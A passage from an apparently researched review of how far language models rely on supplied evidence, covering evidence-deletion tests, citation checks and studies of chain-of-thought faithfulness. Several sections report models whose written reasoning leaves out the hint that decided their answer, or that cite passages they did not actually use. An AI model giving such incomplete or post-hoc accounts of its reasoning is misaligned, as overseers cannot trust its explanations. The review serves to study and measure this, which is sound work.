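The "other text" column is a control in which a similar amount of background text is removed. Removing it hardly affected accuracy on the three standard benchmarks, so the models were reacting to the loss of particular evidence and not just to a shorter input. Some answers still change for no good reason. On MuSiQue, the models lost 2% to 3% of their correct answers when background text was deleted, and BNR includes this kind of instability.

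HotpotQA's BNR of 16.6% is low even for models that take the single-paragraph shortcut. A model that needs only the paragraph containing the answer should still fail when that evidence is removed, which would give a BNR of 50% on two-hop questions. HotpotQA's questions normally have supporting facts in two paragraphs, so 16.6% means about 33 successful deletions per 100 questions. Even if all 33 removed the facts that state the answer, the models must have recovered the answer without those facts about two-thirds of the time.

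For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the test removes only the supporting sentences and leaves the rest of the paragraph in place, which may be part of the explanation. For MuSiQue, it removes the whole gold paragraph. The prompt also told the models to reply with only the answer, so a model had no clear way to report that evidence was missing. A model might have used the evidence carefully when it was present and answered from memory only after it was removed.

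### New names and competing answers

To see how much of this came from memory, *REALHOP* uses its rewritten questions, which replace the original people and things with invented ones. In the paper's example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, which is on display at the Harbor Museum. A model can't remember this from training. But if *Winter Letters* is the only manuscript in the text, the model can still name the museum after a tester deletes the sentence about Hale's son.

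The rewritten text therefore includes a competing chain. Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at the West Museum. The model then needs the family relationship to choose between the manuscripts.

New names and competing chains together raised the average BNR from 27.4% to 94.4% across all 790 MuSiQue questions. The models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rewritten questions correctly. The increase was about as large on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so a change in which questions were counted doesn't explain it. Deleting background text from the rewritten questions made the models lose 7% to 10% of their correct answers, while deleting gold evidence made them lose about 94%.

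A smaller experiment with 73 questions separates some of the changes. The figures are again averages for the three models, in percent:

| Version of the questions | Accuracy | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| New names and rewritten gold evidence | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, plus less constrained false chains | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, plus strictly matched false chains | 87.9 | 86.8 |
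| The same, plus both kinds of false chain | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Renaming had a large effect, although the experiment doesn't completely isolate it because the new text also splits some facts into parts that the reader must combine. For example, one sentence might give a manuscript's entry number in an exhibition catalogue, and another might give the museum listed for that entry.

A model that needed only the paragraph with the answer would have a BNR of about 41% on these questions, given their mix of two, three and four hops. On the original questions the models were well below that, so they often recovered the answer even without that paragraph. With new names they were above it, as they should be, since nothing else in the text gives the invented answer. About 41 points of the 57.9% are therefore almost automatic. Excluding those points, deleting evidence for an earlier hop stopped the correct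 answer only about 29% of the time. With both kinds of false chain, the same calculation gives about 85%.

So the earlier hops mattered mostly because of the false chains. These chains also affect how to interpret a failure, because once a tester breaks the correct chain, a false chain may be the only complete one left, and a model may follow it instead of guessing. The high BNR shows that the models needed the gold evidence to pick the right chain in this text, but they might not use the same evidence in an ordinary MuSiQue question, where they had no competing chain to rule out.

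### Removing a model's own citations

BNR deletes the gold evidence, which may not be the evidence a model would cite. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes the sentences the model cites. In its method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, a model gives a verdict on a claim and cites sentences from the supplied text. The tester deletes those sentences and asks again. If the model cites other sentences, the tester deletes those too, for up to four rounds.

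Deng and colleagues use only claims whose correct verdict is Supported or Refuted. Once the evidence is gone, a model should answer NEI, so its accuracy against the original verdicts should fall to zero. If $a_0$ is its accuracy with all the text and $a_r$ its accuracy after $r$ rounds of deletion, their three measures are

$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}, \qquad ER = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0}, \qquad IO = 1 - \frac{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4}{4}.$$

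Immediate sensitivity (IS) is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses in the first round. End-state retention (ER) is the share lost by the last round. Ideal offset (IO) is 1 minus the model's average accuracy over the four rounds. The last two names are misleading, because a high "retention" means the model kept few of its verdicts and a high "offset" means it was close to the ideal.

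These are the results on FEVER for four models without special training, in percent. The last two columns follow from the definitions:

| Model | Accuracy, all text | IS | ER | IO | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
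| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 | 46.7 | 26.7 |

GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate at the start, but it kept 45% of that accuracy after the sentences it had cited were removed. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a Llama model cited a sentence that supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When that sentence was removed, the model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated one. In later rounds, models often cited sentence numbers that didn't exist.

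Deng and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on memorised knowledge than on the evidence, but the results don't support that for all four models. A verdict that rests on memory alone should survive every round, because deleting text leaves the model's memory unchanged. By the fourth round, Gemini and Qwen had kept almost none of their verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was half what it had been in the first. Many of the verdicts that survived round one therefore seem to have depended on text that had not yet been deleted. The shorter text itself may also have made the models more likely to answer NEI.

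The first deletion left much of the gold evidence in place, because the models' first citations covered only 65% to 70% of it. But this can't explain why the models differ so much, since Llama cited slightly more of the gold evidence than Gemini did and its verdicts still survived more than twice as often.

The researchers also looked for signs of memorisation inside a model by comparing the neurons most active when it judged claims from evidence with those most active when it judged claims from general knowledge. The two groups overlapped by 73.3%. The researchers take the neurons found only in the knowledge group as a sign of memorised facts, but the two prompts also gave different instructions, and only one included a document. Either difference could have activated different neurons.

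### Why an answer can survive

Memory is the most obvious reason a model's answer might stay the same when the supporting facts are removed, but its influence depends heavily on the setting. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted facts they had memorised, such as the capitals of countries. Rephrasing the question could change how often a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points. A deletion test removes facts instead of contradicting them, but the result is still a good reason to repeat such a test with several prompts.

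A tester can check for memorised answers by asking the question with no text at all, but this misses some of them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave correct answers from insufficient text even on questions they got wrong without any text. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text names the film's actresses but not their roles. A model that couldn't name the actress unaided might recall the role once it sees her name. Replacing the names, as in *REALHOP*, also prevents this kind of recall.

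Another reason the answer may not change is that the evidence is duplicated. For the FEVER claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, dozens of sentences about his films would serve equally well, so deleting one or two should not change a careful reader's answer. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates make it hard to tell, in their own results, whether a model used the text or its memory.

*REALHOP* includes a rough check for repeated information in long documents. It deletes a random fifth of each document in LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions, and does this three times, choosing a new fifth each time. If each answer depended on a single passage, a correct answer would have about a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of staying correct through all three deletions. For the three models, between 75% and 82% of correct answers did. Many of these documents probably contain the needed information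 in more than one place, although memory and lucky guesses could have the same effect.

A model can also guess from what remains after a fact is deleted. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question asking which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie. Someone who knows nothing about either has an even chance of being right. On questions like this, a model that used both facts, remembered nothing from training and guessed after each deletion would have a BNR of only about 50%.

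In Joren and colleagues' tests, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text didn't contain enough information to answer them. Joren and colleagues think the models got most of these answers from memory. The figures depend on another model's labels for which texts were sufficient, and that model labelled 55.4% of the texts for MuSiQue questions insufficient. All of those questions came from MuSiQue's answerable set, so some of the texts labelled insufficient may have contained enough information.

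An answer can also survive the deletion of the passage a model cited because the model cited the wrong passage. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a Qwen model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still there. Deleting the summary would probably not change the answer, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored all the text.

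This happened for 14% of the model's cited statements on one set of Wikipedia questions. Citing the copied words isn't always a mistake, since they partly state the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a comparison with unedited text. When they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another statement, the model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time. It had cited the same passage 100% of the time before the edit, so the high rate isn't evidence that the planted words attracted citations.

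### Used, but not needed

A model may have used a fact even if its answer stays the same when that fact is deleted. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, draws on philosophical work on causation to explain why. An event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, but it can also be a cause if the outcome would have happened anyway. When several events are each enough to produce an outcome, removing any one of them leaves the outcome unchanged, so a test that deletes them one at a time will miss them all.

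Deleting the paragraph that contains "Malfunkshun" can leave the answer unchanged even when the model used that paragraph. The model might both read the name in the text and remember it from training, with either source enough for the answer. Or it might take the name from the text and rely on memory only if the text is missing. The *REALHOP* paper accepts this limit and presents BNR as a measure of whether an answer survives deletion, not of whether the model used a hop internally.

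Mueller also points out that dependence doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, a model might get Andrew Wood's name from sentence 7 of the Malfunkshun example and use it to find his earlier band. If sentence 7 is deleted, the model can get the name from sentence 2 instead, so the answer stays the same even though it originally depended on a name taken from sentence 7.

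### Needed, but not for the intended reasoning

A changed answer is better evidence that the deleted text mattered, but it does not show that the model reasoned from that text as the question writer intended. Min and colleagues' BERT model, which could not combine paragraphs, would usually fail if a tester deleted the paragraph containing the answer. It could still reach a BNR of about 50% on two-hop questions, which is about as high as the three much newer models scored on the questions with plausible distractors.

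A BNR near 100% would rule out that shortcut, but not every form of disconnected reasoning. A model could check separately for each supporting fact, as XLNet did in Trivedi and colleagues' sufficiency test, and withhold its answer if any were missing. Removing any one fact would then change the output, even though the model never uses one fact to interpret another.

The model may also be reacting to something other than the missing fact, such as the length of the evidence. The text gets shorter with every round of Fact-Ablated Evaluation, so a classifier that is more likely to predict NEI when the evidence is short could score very well. A control that deletes the same amount of uncited text would expose such a classifier.

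When a larger fact-checking system changes its answer after the supporting facts are removed, the change may come from the software around the language model. Pavlíček and colleagues distinguish cases in which the model answers that the evidence is insufficient from cases in which a validation rule in that software overrides the model's verdict. Both produce the same final output, so a tester has to check the model's verdict before the software applies the rule to tell whether the model responded to the missing evidence.

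## Does the model's written reasoning match the evidence it used?

A list of cited sentences doesn't show how the model connected them. Language models can also write out their reasoning step by step, including intermediate answers, so a checker can look for the hop where something went wrong. But the written steps may misrepresent how the model reached its answer, even if every fact they state is true.

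### Checking a trace step by step

Researchers call the model's written steps a trace. To compare a trace with gold evidence, a checker splits it into steps, usually with one claim each, and matches each step to the closest item in the benchmark's record, which is a sentence in HotpotQA, a triple in 2WikiMultiHopQA or a sub-question in MuSiQue. The checker then checks whether the supplied text, alone or together with earlier steps, entails the step. It can also check the order of the steps in MuSiQue, because the sub-questions are linked, but not in HotpotQA, which gives only a flat list of sentences.

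*Testing Explainability of Chain of Thought for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example a MuSiQue question about what type of animal Xiao Liwu's mother is. Of the 20 paragraphs supplied, two form the gold chain: paragraph 11, which names the mother as Bai Yun, and paragraph 14, which describes Bai Yun as a panda. Paragraph 1 adds that Xiao Liwu is a full sibling of Zhen Zhen, whose mother is also Bai Yun.

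Suppose a model writes:

1. Xiao Liwu's mother is Zhen Zhen.
2. Zhen Zhen is a panda.
3. So Xiao Liwu's mother is a panda.

| Step | Does the text support it? | Does it match the gold chain? | Does it follow from earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, Zhen Zhen is a sibling | No, the mother is Bai Yun | There are none |
| 2 | Yes, since Zhen Zhen's mother is a panda | No, it concerns the wrong animal | No, it is a new fact |
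| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The final answer is correct despite the mistake in step 1, because siblings and their mother belong to the same species. A checker that looked only at the last step would miss the mistake.

*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a more formal way to check a trace. A program translates each step into symbolic logic and tests whether the step follows from a list of premises, each labelled with its source, such as the supplied text or common sense. Here, step 2 would need the common-sense premise that a panda's cub is a panda. If the program can't translate a step, it treats the trace as unverifiable. The labels show where the written argument depends on something outside the text, but they don't show how the model computed its answer.

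### Correct answers with unsupported steps

In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), people checked 2,044 steps in 437 traces from ten models. The questions came from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two sets of logic exam questions. A step passed if the supplied text stated or entailed every new claim in it. The paper calls this context faithfulness, which this report calls support, and distinguishes it from whether the trace reflects the model's own decision process.

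Annotators found that 44.0% of reasoning steps on MuSiQue and 49.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA lacked support. Of the reasoning traces on these two datasets with at least one unsupported step, 51.6% still ended in the correct answer.

These rates are probably much higher than normal, because Pham and colleagues chose test traces that three model judges had disagreed about. Across the full collection of 160,000 traces, the judges were unanimous on 79.2% of steps. The human labels seem reliable (kappa was 0.82), so the study is good evidence that correct answers often accompany bad steps, but it doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary questions.

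On the two multi-hop datasets, 46.2% of the errors were claims with no basis in the text. This category covers both invented facts and true facts the model remembered from training, so a model that correctly recalled Bai Yun's species without the paragraph would fail this check. The other errors were contradictions of the text, claims that information was missing when it was there, and facts attached to the wrong entity, like the mix-up between Zhen Zhen and Bai Yun.

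Larger models generally did better. Across all four datasets, 23.8% of steps were unsupported for the three largest open models (27 to 35 billion parameters), compared with 43.7% for the five with 7 to 14 billion. GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 58.1%.

Models can do some of this checking. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 80.5 at telling supported from unsupported steps, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.4. If unsupported steps are the positive class, flagging every step would score about 61, well below GPT-5.4 but above Llama-3.1-8B, which would make the smaller model useless as a checker. Both models judged traces that other models had already disagreed about.

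### Asking the sub-questions separately

A tester can also ask about each hop directly. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2021) used a trained model to split HotpotQA questions into sub-questions and tested several of the best systems of the time on them. The systems failed a large portion of the sub-questions even when they had answered the full question correctly.

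For the Malfunkshun question, the sub-questions would be which member of Mother Love Bone died just before "Apple" came out, and what that person's former band was. A system that gets the band right but can't name Andrew Wood probably didn't reach the answer through the intended steps. Such a result is consistent with the single-paragraph shortcuts that Min and colleagues had found in HotpotQA.

A system can fail a sub-question without having taken a shortcut on the full question. Systems trained only on HotpotQA's long questions may handle short ones badly because they are unfamiliar, and a program that splits questions automatically will sometimes produce a poor sub-question. Answering both sub-questions correctly also doesn't prove that a system used those answers when it saw the full question.

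Question decomposition is meant to close this gap by making the sub-questions part of the system. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) presents a system that finds evidence for the first hop, then writes a follow-up question whose answer also answers the original question. For example, after finding Andrew Wood, it might write "What was Andrew Wood's former band?" The paper justifies this design more by interpretability than by accuracy.

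If the component that answers the follow-up question doesn't see the original question, the name "Andrew Wood" has to reach it through the written text. A reader can then be sure that the first answer affected the second step, which an ordinary trace can't guarantee. But the component might still answer from memory instead of from the paragraphs.

Decomposition also doesn't guarantee that the steps are true. A system that wrongly identified Zhen Zhen as the mother would generate the question "What type of animal is Zhen Zhen?" and get the right answer, "panda". The trace would still be faithful despite the false step, because the system used that step to reach its answer.

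### Changing the written steps

For an ordinary trace, testers can change the steps and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One test replaces the whole trace with dots. If the model still gives the same answer, it evidently didn't need the text. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their traces in some tasks and ignored them in others.

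As with deleted evidence, the model may have used its written steps even if its answer stays the same, and a changed answer doesn't prove that the steps described its reasons correctly.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, replace the dots with a bad argument. They had OpenAI's o3 write plausible but flawed reasoning towards a wrong answer for 7,186 problems, and inserted it at the start of the model's own reasoning. A model counts as faithful if two conditions hold:

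- Its reasoning, explanation and answer agree with one another, both with and without the inserted argument, or it explains any change of position.
- The inserted argument changes the conclusion of its later reasoning or its answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of outputs from 12 open reasoning models were unfaithful, mostly because they failed the first condition. For example, a model's trace might argue for one answer before the model gives a different one without explanation. Readers can tell that such a trace leaves out part of what led to the final answer, even if they don't know how the model works internally.

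The second condition is more doubtful. The definition counts a model as unfaithful if it spots the planted mistake, explains it and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, but most people would call that careful reasoning. The seven tasks also range from mathematics to legal decisions and don't include HotpotQA, so the 49.7% is not an estimate for multi-hop questions.

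### Removing the evidence that a trace cites

Chen and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the paragraphs that models cite in their own traces. They used 2,417 MuSiQue questions with two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. The test goes as follows:

1. Ask the model to think step by step, list the paragraphs it used in order, and give an answer.
2. Keep only the cited paragraphs, remove the first one cited, or remove all of them.
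3. Ask again, telling the model to answer "unknown" if it can't work out the answer from the text.
4. Compare the two answers, and count them as the same if one contains the other.

As a control, they also removed the same number of paragraphs that the model had not cited. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed:

| Model | Only cited paragraphs kept | One uncited removed | First cited removed | Several uncited removed | All cited removed |
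|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 36.0 | 52.9 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44.4 | 40.9 | 75.4 | 43.4 | 92.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.4 | 27.0 | 58.2 | 29.0 | 85.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the cited paragraphs are neither sufficient nor necessary for the models' answers. They argue that if the cited paragraphs were sufficient, answers would rarely change when all other paragraphs were removed, but between 33% and 44% of answers changed.

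The control makes this hard to accept. DeepSeek changed its answer more often when one uncited paragraph was removed than when all of them were, and reliance on the uncited text can't explain that. A more likely reason is that the second round used a different prompt, which no longer told the model to think step by step and offered "unknown" as an answer. Running the second prompt with all 20 paragraphs would show how many answers change because of the prompt alone. Random variation in the output is a less likely reason, since answers in the "only cited" condition changed about as often when Chen and colleagues set the models to avoid it.

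The evidence on necessity is better, and it shows that these models depended on much of what they cited. Removing the first cited paragraph changed the answer more often than removing an uncited one, by 21 to 34 percentage points. When all cited paragraphs were removed, the difference was 41 to 56 points.

After losing the first cited paragraph, Llama 4 Maverick still answered 35.7% of questions correctly, compared with 66.5% when it had all the text. As in other deletion tests, it may have remembered or guessed some of these answers. It may also have worked some out from other paragraphs. In the Xiao Liwu question, for example, a model without paragraph 11 can still identify the mother from paragraph 1. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the removal using the citations from the second answer, and the share of Llama's answers that changed rose from 58.2% to 73.9%.

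When Qwen was given only the paragraphs it had cited, its answers changed more often on longer chains. It gave the same answer on 60.9% of two-hop questions, 52.2% of three-hop questions and 42.0% of four-hop questions. On average, the models' citations covered only 79% to 84% of the gold paragraphs, and a longer chain gives a model more chances to leave one out. Whatever the effect of the prompt, some traces probably left out a paragraph the question required.

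### Comparing each step with the facts behind it

Removing paragraphs tests the final answer, but a reasoning trace also contains intermediate claims. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tests each step against the supplied text and against the parts of that text that seem to have influenced the step.

The method turns the supplied facts and the steps into simple logical statements. It then uses counterfactual attribution to find which facts the model relied on while writing each step, by estimating what would have happened if the facts had been different. Two checkers then judge whether the step follows: an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, and a language model that judges entailment.

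Each step gets three scores. Let $C$ be all the supplied facts and $A_i$ the ones that appear to have influenced step $s_i$. In simplified form, the scores address these questions:

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does $C$ entail $s_i$? |
| Validity | Does $A_i$ entail $s_i$? |
| Utility | Does $s_i$ help the model reach its final answer? |

The method combines the three into a faithfulness score.

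In strict logic, a valid step is always grounded, because anything that follows from some of the facts also follows from all of them. The useful case is a step that is grounded but not valid. Suppose a model writes that Xiao Liwu's mother is Bai Yun, but would have written the same thing whatever the paragraphs contained. The text supports the step and the step matches the gold chain, so comparing it with the gold evidence wouldn't show that the model didn't get it from the text.

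Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT consistently did better than causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioural monitoring on HotpotQA and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and QASC. They also found reasoning steps that were both unfaithful and harmful to the model's final decision.

A validity score's reliability depends mostly on the attribution, which duplicated evidence can distort just as it can distort a deletion test. Paragraphs 1 and 11 both reveal who Xiao Liwu's mother is, so an estimate based on changing one at a time could mark a faithful step as invalid. Translation into logic can also introduce errors, for instance by losing a qualification such as "former". Even so, the score comes closer to testing whether the reasoning matches the evidence the model used than checking a step against the whole text does.

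### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

A model's written reasoning can be correct throughout and still omit the fact that decided the answer. To see how often this happens, researchers insert a hint that changes the model's answer and then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie (2026) tested six small open models on 450 questions about science, arithmetic and general facts. They put the correct answer into the prompt, disguised as the user's guess. For each model, they took 30 cases in which the answer changed from wrong to right after the guess was added. One of the researchers then read the 180 reasoning traces, checking whether each one acknowledged the guess and, if not, whether its argument was valid.

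Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the traces left out the guess, and 37% to 59% of those gave a valid argument for the answer. In total, about 173 of the 180 traces left out the guess, and about 87 of those gave a valid argument. Richards and colleagues conclude that traces can't currently serve as auditable evidence of reasoning, since a reader can't spot this kind of omission.

The experiment has a weakness in how it identifies the cases. Without the guess, the models scored between 10% and 43.5% on the yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%, so many of the "wrong" answers were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The guess may have corrected only the form of the answer, which would leave the model less to acknowledge. Inserting a neutral sentence in place of the guess would also have shown how many answers change anyway. Richards and colleagues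 present the study as proof that such traces exist, not as an estimate of how common they are, and it is fairly convincing for that purpose.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests in general. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many components, so any short text about it must leave things out. An omission may therefore make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful.

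They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models answered multiple-choice and yes/no questions with hints towards a different answer from the one they had first given. The hint was an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor, a piece of metadata or a black square beside an option. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention it in every setting. Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests:

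| Test | What counts as faithful | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dots in place of the trace | The answer changes | More than 20% of the flagged traces in many settings, and up to 60% |
| Unlearning | Training the model to forget one of the steps changes its answer | At least 50% of the flagged traces it could be used on for Llama-3.2-3B, fewer for Gemma-3-4B |
| Repeated sampling | At least one of 16 traces mentions the hint | Nearly 90% for Gemma with the professor's opinion, under 50% for the other two models |

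The repeated-sampling test is the one most directly about incompleteness. If $n$ sampled traces end in the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of $k$ traces includes a mention is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The probability that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint rises steeply with $k$, which Zaman and Srivastava take as a sign that models often use the hint but lack room to mention it. But this probability rises with $k$ whenever any trace mentions the hint. If 16 of 128 traces do, it goes from 12.5% for one trace to about 90% for 16, without making the other 112 traces any more informative.

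They reply to this kind of objection that the curves stayed almost flat for metadata and black squares, whereas occasional luck should produce similar growth for every hint. But if models almost never mention those two hints, luck would also produce curves that start near zero and stay there. The test shows that models can mention a professor's opinion, but not that a particular trace omits it just because the trace is compressed.

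Their causal mediation analysis is stronger evidence. Let $x$ be the original question and $c$ the trace written for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c),$$

averaged over questions. The indirect effect shows what happens when the model sees the original question with a trace written under the influence of the hint. Say the probability of the hinted answer is 10% with the original trace and 50% with the new one. The indirect effect is then 40 points, even though the hint itself is nowhere in the input.

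When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The traces therefore helped produce the answer rather than just being added after the decision.

Even so, a trace could affect the answer without showing why the model argued for that answer and not another. A model might read the professor's opinion, look for arguments that favour it, and then be swayed by those arguments. Someone checking which evidence the answer rests on needs to know about the professor's opinion. For that purpose, leaving out a decisive fact is a serious failure whether or not we call it unfaithful, while leaving out a minor one, like sentence 4 in the Malfunkshun example, hardly matters.

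The measured rate of omissions also depends on how they are detected. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from 12 open reasoning models, all cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The classifiers judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of cases. The differences were much larger for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A classifier that mostly looked for mentions of the hint counted 97.3% of those traces as acknowledging it, while a model asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer counted 53.9%.

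All of these rates are far above the 10% or less in Richards and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and hints, so they don't contradict each other, but neither study's rates apply to written reasoning in general. Zaman and Srivastava's judge was also poor at finding mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Their results from the dots and unlearning tests held up when they used only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

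### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A trace can match the gold chain exactly and still be unfaithful. A model that recognises Xiao Liwu as a panda can answer the question at once, since a panda's mother is a panda. It might then write that the mother is Bai Yun and that Bai Yun is a panda, because explanations of this answer normally include those steps. Both steps are true and supported by the text, but the model used neither to reach its answer.

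A trace can also be faithful even if it differs from the gold chain. For example, the model might identify Bai Yun through Zhen Zhen in paragraph 1 and write out that same step.

Models can also combine facts without writing any steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using two older models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and two- to four-hop questions about facts the models had memorised. They copied the model's internal state at a given layer into a different prompt and checked which entity the model then named. This was often a bridge entity, so the models seem to have represented intermediate answers that they never wrote down.

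The bridge entities and the answer didn't always become readable in the order of the hops. On two-hop questions, Llama's first bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, as one would expect from step-by-step reasoning. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The researchers looked for the bridge entity at the question's subject and for the answer at the question's last word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers and selects among them later. If so, a trace that presents the four hops in logical order would describe a valid argument but not the order in which the model retrieved the facts.

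In the same data, sub-questions are a limited guide because Llama often had all the facts but failed to combine them. It could answer every single-hop question for 2,508 of the multi-hop questions, but it got only 1,214 of those multi-hop questions right (48%).

Researchers may be able to read an entity from a model's internal state even when the model doesn't use it to answer, so the layer numbers alone don't establish how the model reasoned. Liu and colleagues did find that disturbing some of these early states made the correct answer less likely. But their models answered from memory, and a model may combine facts differently when they are in supplied paragraphs, as in HotpotQA.

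## Does training on supporting facts make a model rely on them?

Developers can also use gold evidence to train a model. Besides correcting wrong answers, they can correct the model when it cites the wrong sentences, keeps its verdict after the evidence is removed, or writes a step that the evidence doesn't support. This often raises evidence scores, and sometimes answer scores too. It is harder to tell whether the model now relies on the evidence or has only learned to produce the output that training rewards.

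### A small gain on HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues tried this when they released HotpotQA. They trained their model to answer questions and, at the same time, to classify each sentence as a supporting fact or not. They also tested how well it answered when they gave it less text to search:

| Training and input | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained on answers only, all ten paragraphs | 56.19 |
| Trained on answers and supporting facts, all ten paragraphs | 58.28 |
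| Only the two gold paragraphs | 63.58 |
| Only the supporting facts | 66.98 |

Training on the supporting facts raised the score about 2 points above that of the answer-only version. Giving the model only the supporting facts raised it almost 11 points, so the training achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. Yang and colleagues call their method "most likely suboptimal".

The 2-point gain may not come from greater reliance on the facts. The two tasks share the model's lower layers, so training it to classify sentences may have improved how it represents text in general.

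### Training on missing evidence

Deng and colleagues, who tested models by repeatedly deleting the sentences they cited, also trained a model to respond to such deletions. Their method is called REAL and has no connection with the REALHOP benchmark. It builds on ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model sees a claim $c$ with a set of sentences $S$ and learns to give the correct verdict $l^*$ and the gold evidence $E^*$. REAL adds a second example for each claim, with the gold evidence removed from the text and NEI (not enough information) as the correct verdict. The loss is

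$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REAL}} = -\log P_\theta(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) \;-\; \log P_\theta(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an output and $\varnothing$ means that it cites nothing. The first term penalises a wrong verdict or citation when the text is complete. The second penalises any verdict other than NEI once the evidence is gone.

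If FEVER's annotators missed evidence, the second kind of example would teach the model to answer NEI (not enough info) when the text still settled the claim. Deng and colleagues therefore used three other language models to look for missed evidence, and added the sentences that most of these models chose.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER with and without each of these additions. In the table, strict accuracy requires the right verdict and at least one gold sentence, and immediate sensitivity is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when its cited sentences are first deleted. The last column follows from the paper's other figures:

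| Training | Strict accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | Verdict accuracy after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.87 | 10.75 | 85.6 |
| Ordinary, plus extra evidence labels | 94.52 | 10.80 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary, plus examples without evidence | 92.24 | 98.82 | 0.0 |
| REAL (both additions) | 94.28 | 99.06 | 0.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and REAL differ by less than half a point on strict accuracy but are at opposite ends of the scale on sensitivity. A good score for verdict and evidence together is evidently a poor guide to what a model will do when the evidence is removed. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model less sensitive than it was without any training, when its sensitivity was 43.79.

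### What did the two models learn?

Sensitivity may have been low after ordinary fine-tuning because the model kept choosing between Supported and Refuted, the only labels it had learned. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's own NEI claims, so this model apparently never saw NEI as a correct output.

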